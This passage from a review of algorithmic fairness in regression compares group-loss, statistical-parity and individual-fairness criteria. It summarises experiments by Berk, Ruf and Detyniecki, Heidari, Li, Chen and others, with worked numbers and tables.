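Such limits are hard to check because most people have only one recorded outcome. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) assumes that each person faces many classification tasks and defines each person's error rate as their average error over those tasks. All but a small share of people must have error rates close to a common value, γ. The definition doesn't limit γ, so everyone could have the same high error rate. A regression version could average a student's squared errors over many courses.

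*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) proves that, with a single outcome per person, no method can reliably estimate the largest gap between any group's loss and the average loss if all groups count equally, however small they are. Estimation becomes possible if smaller groups count for less. The paper also shows that the loss of a group with a share p of the population is within s/√p of the average, where s is the standard deviation of individual losses. In the group of 100 with one squared error of 100, s is 9.95, so a single member's squared error can differ from the average by at most 99.5. The squared error of 100 is 99 above the average, so the bound can be improved only slightly.

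Duchi and colleagues instead limit the loss of every subpopulation above a chosen size, without using group labels. They calculate each person's expected loss given their features, then average it over the share α of people for whom it is highest. Suppose the expected loss is 0.6 for 20% of people and 0.1 for the rest. With α = 0.4, the average is 0.35, so any group that is defined by features and contains at least 40% of the population meets ζ = 0.35. A racial group of that size might not meet it if race is related to outcomes in ways the features don't capture. Duchi and colleagues therefore extend the method to hidden factors whose effect on expected loss is limited.

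One way to estimate expected losses from single outcomes is to assume that people with similar features have similar expected losses. Individual fairness helps satisfy this assumption. If the loss is absolute error and the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with people's features, a Lipschitz model's expected loss does too.

The guarantee still requires a great deal of data. With ten features, halving the estimation error takes about 2,000 times as many examples, even at the guarantee's fastest rate. In simulated linear regressions with absolute error, the method did much better than the guarantee suggests. Even with 50 features, its loss on the worst-off 5% of the population was lower than that of ordinary training once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

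## Experiments that score regression models on several criteria

Proofs show which criteria a model can meet together, but not how its scores on those criteria will change on real data. Measuring that requires training a model for one criterion and scoring its predictions on another. Few researchers have done this for regression. Three early studies, published from 2017 to 2021, each cover part of the question.

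### The price of three penalties

Berk and colleagues trained linear and logistic models on six datasets, using each of their penalties in turn (individual, group and, for yes/no outcomes, hybrid). Communities and Crime and a set of 5,969 prison sentences had numerical outcomes. The other four had yes/no outcomes: an income above $50,000 (Adult), violent reoffending (COMPAS), credit card default in Taiwan, and passing the bar exam (Law School). For those four, the researchers measured the mean squared error between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

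They express the cost of each penalty as a "price of fairness". They measure the penalty of a model trained without any fairness term, then look for the most accurate model whose penalty is at most a share α of that amount:

price(α) = (lowest error with a penalty of at most α × the original penalty) / (original error).

A price of 1.2 at α = 0.5 means that halving the penalty raises the mean squared error by 20%.

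The paper plots how much accuracy is lost as the limit on each fairness penalty tightens, and the curves differed widely. On COMPAS and the sentencing data, large cuts in the penalties reduced accuracy only slightly. On Communities and Crime and Law School, accuracy fell steadily as the limit tightened. Individual fairness usually reduced accuracy more than group fairness did, but on the credit default data, accuracy fell substantially under the group and hybrid penalties and much less under the individual one.

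A model's group penalty cannot exceed its individual penalty, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares and the pair weights are at most 1. Reducing the individual penalty to zero therefore reduces the group penalty to zero too. But the price of fairness measures each penalty relative to its own starting value. If the original model has an individual penalty of 0.40 and a group penalty of 0.10, halving the individual penalty guarantees only that the group penalty is at most 0.20, twice its starting value. Berk and colleagues also found that models trained with the group penalty overfitted more easily. Cross-validation then chose a stronger penalty on large coefficients, which sometimes made the price of fairness higher for the group penalty than for the individual one.

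A low price of fairness can also indicate a weak original model. A constant prediction has no fairness penalty, so the price can never exceed the best constant's error divided by the original error. For the two datasets with numerical outcomes, the researchers rescaled the outcomes to a variance of 1, so the best constant has an error of 1. The price can then reach 2.5 if the original error is 0.4, but at most 1.25 if it is 0.8, because that model has little accuracy to lose. The researchers acknowledge that linear models perform poorly on some of the paper's datasets.

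Berk and colleagues caution, as their most important message, that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness appears to be "quite domain-dependent", without universal rules. Their six datasets are enough to support that warning, but they don't show how one criterion affects another, since each curve plots only the overall error and the penalty used in training. The group penalty also differs from statistical parity, because it gives more weight to pairs with similar outcomes.

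### How far individual predictions move

In *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) asked what happens to individuals when a company replaces an ordinary model with one trained for parity. They work at the insurer AXA and were concerned that customers whose prices rise sharply may leave. They trained ordinary models, and parity models using the 2019 algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, on the Adult, Communities and Crime, and Law School datasets. They then compared the old and new predictions for 1,000 records from each dataset.

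The table shows results for Communities and Crime when the old and new models were both linear. Predictions are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Slack ε | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Largest rise | Largest fall | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary model | 0.485 | | | |
| 0.23 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.024 | −0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.389 | 0.125 | 0.272 | −0.021 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.125 | 0.423 | −0.035 |
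| 0.06 | 0.233 | 0.134 | 0.520 | −0.046 |
| 0.02 | 0.115 | 0.142 | 0.797 | −0.059 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.722 | −0.063 |

Moving closer to parity generally meant larger drops in the predictions for the most affected communities. The changes were much smaller on the Law School data. With a slack of 0.01, the distance from parity fell from 0.392 to 0.128, and no student's predicted grade rose by more than 0.123 or fell by more than 0.058.

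Ruf and Detyniecki compare one person's predictions under two models, and they stress that this does not measure individual fairness, which compares two similar people under one model. Their figures can still be used to calculate a limit on how differently the new model treats similar cases. If two communities had the same original prediction, their new predictions can differ by at most the largest rise plus the largest fall. At the strictest slack, this limit is 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847, which gives almost no protection on a scale from 0 to 1. For the law students it is 0.18. The paper doesn't report how much the predictions for similar communities or students actually differed.

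Parity did not cause all of this movement. In ten of the twelve settings tested, the largest rise in a prediction was 0.125, even when the slack was so loose that the distance from parity hardly changed. This is probably because the ordinary linear model predicted a crime rate below zero for one community, and the new model could not predict negative rates. Changing the type of model also moves predictions. When a fair linear model with a slack of 0.06 replaced a random forest on the Law School data, the distance from parity rose from 0.338 to 0.383, yet one student's prediction fell by 0.246. When the same fair model replaced an ordinary linear one, the largest fall was 0.027.

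The Adult results are harder to trust. For slacks up to 0.08, the models meant to be fair were further from parity than the ordinary ones, with distances as high as 0.47 compared with 0.14. One predicted probability rose by 1.011, which is impossible if both predictions are between 0 and 1. The paper's losses also look too small to be mean squared errors. The changes on the other two datasets are therefore more useful.

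Some of the lost accuracy was avoidable. With a slack of 0.01, the average predicted crime rate fell by 0.063, about a quarter of the average actual rate. Adding 0.063 back to every prediction would not change the distance from parity. If the ordinary model was right on average, this addition would also cut the mean squared error by 0.063², or about 0.004.

One of the paper's proposed remedies lowers everyone's new prediction by the largest rise, so that nobody's prediction goes up. On the Law School data with a slack of 0.02, this changes the average shift from −0.005 to −0.102. Differences between people's predictions stay the same, so the model is exactly as close to parity and to individual fairness as before. But predictions are about a tenth of the grade scale too low on average, which adds about 0.01 to the overall loss.

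Another remedy compresses all the changes into a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and then centres them on zero. This pulls predictions back towards the ordinary model. Ruf and Detyniecki tried it on the Adult dataset, where it improved accuracy but made parity slightly worse.

### A minimum level of welfare

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, trained models to meet a different requirement and then measured group and individual fairness. The title refers to John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. The paper defines a person's benefit as

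b = prediction − outcome + 1,

and requires the average of b^α to be at least τ, where α is between 0 and 1. A lower α gives more weight to people with small benefits.

This requirement depends on the direction of each error, unlike a limit on group loss. If a high prediction is desirable, predicting 0.2 too high raises someone's benefit to 1.2 and predicting 0.2 too low cuts it to 0.8, although the squared error is 0.04 in both cases.

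The regression test used Communities and Crime, with the scale reversed so that higher values meant less crime. Heidari and colleagues compared communities where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian with the rest. For individual fairness, they used the difference between two communities' true outcomes as the distance and averaged this violation over all pairs:

max(0, |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| − |yᵢ − yⱼ|).

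If two communities have outcomes of 0.5 and 0.6 but predictions of 0.3 and 0.7, the violation is the gap in predictions minus the gap in outcomes, or 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A perfect model has no violations, so this measure partly rewards accuracy, as the individual penalty of Berk and colleagues does.

As the researchers raised τ, the average violation and the gap between the groups' mean predictions both fell at first and then rose again, with the violation returning to about its original level. The difference between the groups in the average size of underpredictions fell to zero. The difference in the average size of overpredictions also fell, but levelled off above zero.

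The later rise happened because the model met high values of τ mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that when outcomes are an exact linear function of the features, the best model under any τ above 1 adds τ^(1/α) − 1 to everyone's prediction. With α = 0.8 and τ = 1.1, that is about 0.127. This shift doesn't change the gap between the groups' mean predictions or the violations for each pair, but it raises each group's loss from zero to 0.127², or about 0.016.

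The difference in underpredictions vanishes once the model overpredicts for everyone, because neither group then has any underpredictions. A developer who looked only at that difference would see an improvement even though both groups' losses had grown.

### Regression studies since then

Later experiments made some of the missing comparisons. Zhao measured group errors in a Law School test of models trained for parity, and Xu and Strohmer calculated how far a parity correction could move apart the predictions for similar people. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no regression study that reports group losses, statistical parity and individual fairness for the same model.

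Recent studies of parity mostly report its effect on overall accuracy. When Wang and colleagues set the tolerance at half the original W₂ distance in a simulation, the distance on test data fell by almost half. Mean squared error rose only about a quarter as much as under exact parity, as the theory predicts. A second simulated dataset showed the same pattern.

*Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (Li, Levy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a study of all three criteria, although its method is not a regression model. Li, Levy and colleagues choose sets of rules that recommend actions, such as advising a group of software developers to study computer science, and estimate how much each rule would raise people's incomes or credit scores. They adapt statistical parity by limiting the difference between the gains of a protected group and everyone else, and bounded group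 loss by requiring a minimum gain for the protected group. Either requirement can apply to the whole set of rules or to each rule separately. They call the rule-by-rule version individual fairness, although it doesn't compare similar people.

One experiment tested the statistical parity version on a survey of 38,000 software developers. The protected group was developers in countries with a low GDP, and the limit on the difference was $10,000 a year.

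| Where the limit applies | Gain for protected group | Gain for others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | $18,433 | $32,627 | $14,194 |
| to the whole set | $17,999 | $27,998 | $10,000 |
| to each rule | $14,241 | $28,256 | $14,015 |

Applying the limit to the whole set of rules narrowed the difference in gains between the protected group and everyone else, but only by reducing everyone else's gains. Applying it to each rule cost the protected group about $4,200 and left the difference almost unchanged. The difference can exceed $10,000 even when every rule meets the limit, because several rules may apply to the same person, and the calculation assumes that protected people follow the worst of them and everyone else follows the best.

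The minimum-gain version, tested on 1,000 German credit records with single women as the protected group, showed a similar contrast. Applying the minimum to the whole set raised their gain from 0.27 to 0.30 and cut the difference from 0.12 to 0.09. Applying it to each rule lowered their gain to 0.23 and widened the difference to 0.14. The minimum was only 0.1, which the unconstrained rules already met on average, so the changes may come more from the approximate search for good rules than from the requirement.

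### Supporting evidence from classifiers

Larger comparisons exist for yes/no classifiers. They can suggest what to look for in regression, but they don't measure how far predictions are from numerical outcomes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, applied 17 methods for reducing group unfairness to eight tasks and seven types of model. The difference in selection rates fell significantly in 59% of cases, but the difference in error rates fell in only 24%. Accuracy dropped significantly in 66%. Changes in the two fairness measures had a correlation of −0.154 overall, and only 10 of the 56 combinations of task and model showed the same pattern. An improvement in parity is therefore a poor guide to how a method changed the difference in error rates.

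One method, which transforms the data to hide information about group membership, had the best average rank for statistical parity and the worst for error-rate differences. The Adult data illustrate how this can happen. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone satisfies statistical parity exactly, but it misclassifies 31% of the men and 11% of the women. It therefore misses accuracy parity by 20 percentage points, although it would meet a 35% limit on each group's error rate.

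Group and individual measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) studied data anonymised so that each record is identical to at least k − 1 others. Anonymisation replaces exact values with ranges and removes some records. On Adult, with k = 100, the difference in selection rates between men and women rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68, while the average difference between predictions for similar people fell close to zero.

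Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the improvement in individual fairness largely to the blurred data and warn against treating it as a real gain. If the data record two people aged 31 and 39 only as "30 to 39", a model has less room to treat them differently. However, people aged 29 and 30 can fall into separate ranges and get different predictions. The improvement also depended on how individual fairness was measured. The largest ratio of the difference between two people's predictions to the distance between them got worse for k between 2 and 50.

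### Why the results are hard to compare

Five of the regression studies used the Communities and Crime dataset, but they didn't all divide it into the same groups. Their results could therefore agree because of peculiarities in that dataset, or differ because the studies formed groups differently.

The studies also define similarity differently. Some use true outcomes, while Xu and Strohmer mainly use original predictions. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measured group and individual fairness together in classifiers. They note that building a model with one distance measure and scoring it with another could change the results.

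Missing group losses are a bigger obstacle. Suppose two groups each have a loss of 0.40, and a fairness penalty raises the overall loss by 20%, to 0.48. The price of fairness is 1.2 however the increase is split between the groups. Both groups' losses may have risen to 0.48, or only the smaller group's loss may have risen. If that group makes up 11% of the data, as in the crime data of Berk and colleagues, its loss would then be about 1.1.

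Studies that mention group loss or error may not report how accurate a model is for each group. Germino and colleagues describe bounded group loss as the difference in error between groups, which is closer to accuracy parity. Charpentier and colleagues measure the error of their fair models against the ordinary model's predictions, so the ordinary model has zero error by construction. This error measures how much the correction changed the predictions, not how accurate they are for each group.

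The table below covers the main experiments. No regression model in it was trained to limit group loss and then tested for statistical parity or individual fairness.

| Study | What it optimised | What else it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression** | | | |
| Berk and colleagues | individual, group or hybrid penalty | overall error | worsened, by amounts that varied widely |
| Agarwal and colleagues | statistical parity | overall loss | almost the same, but worse on Communities and Crime |
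| Ruf and Detyniecki | statistical parity | movement of individual predictions | up to 0.80 on Communities and Crime and 0.12 on Law School between linear models |
| Heidari and colleagues | minimum welfare | mean gap and individual violations | improved, then worsened again |
| Zhao | statistical parity | sum of group errors | improved, then returned to its starting level |
| Xu and Strohmer | statistical parity | guaranteed limit on differences between similar people | worsened |
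| Wang and colleagues | partial parity | overall error | worsened, but much less than under exact parity |
| **Causal rules** | | | |
| Li and colleagues | limit on the difference in gains for each rule | difference across the whole set | almost the same |
| Li and colleagues | minimum gain for each rule | difference across the whole set | slightly worsened |
| **Classifiers** | | | |
| Chen and colleagues | various group criteria | parity and error-rate difference | improved in 59% and 24% of cases |
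| Arcolezi and colleagues | anonymity | parity | worsened |
| Arcolezi and colleagues | anonymity | average difference between similar people | improved |
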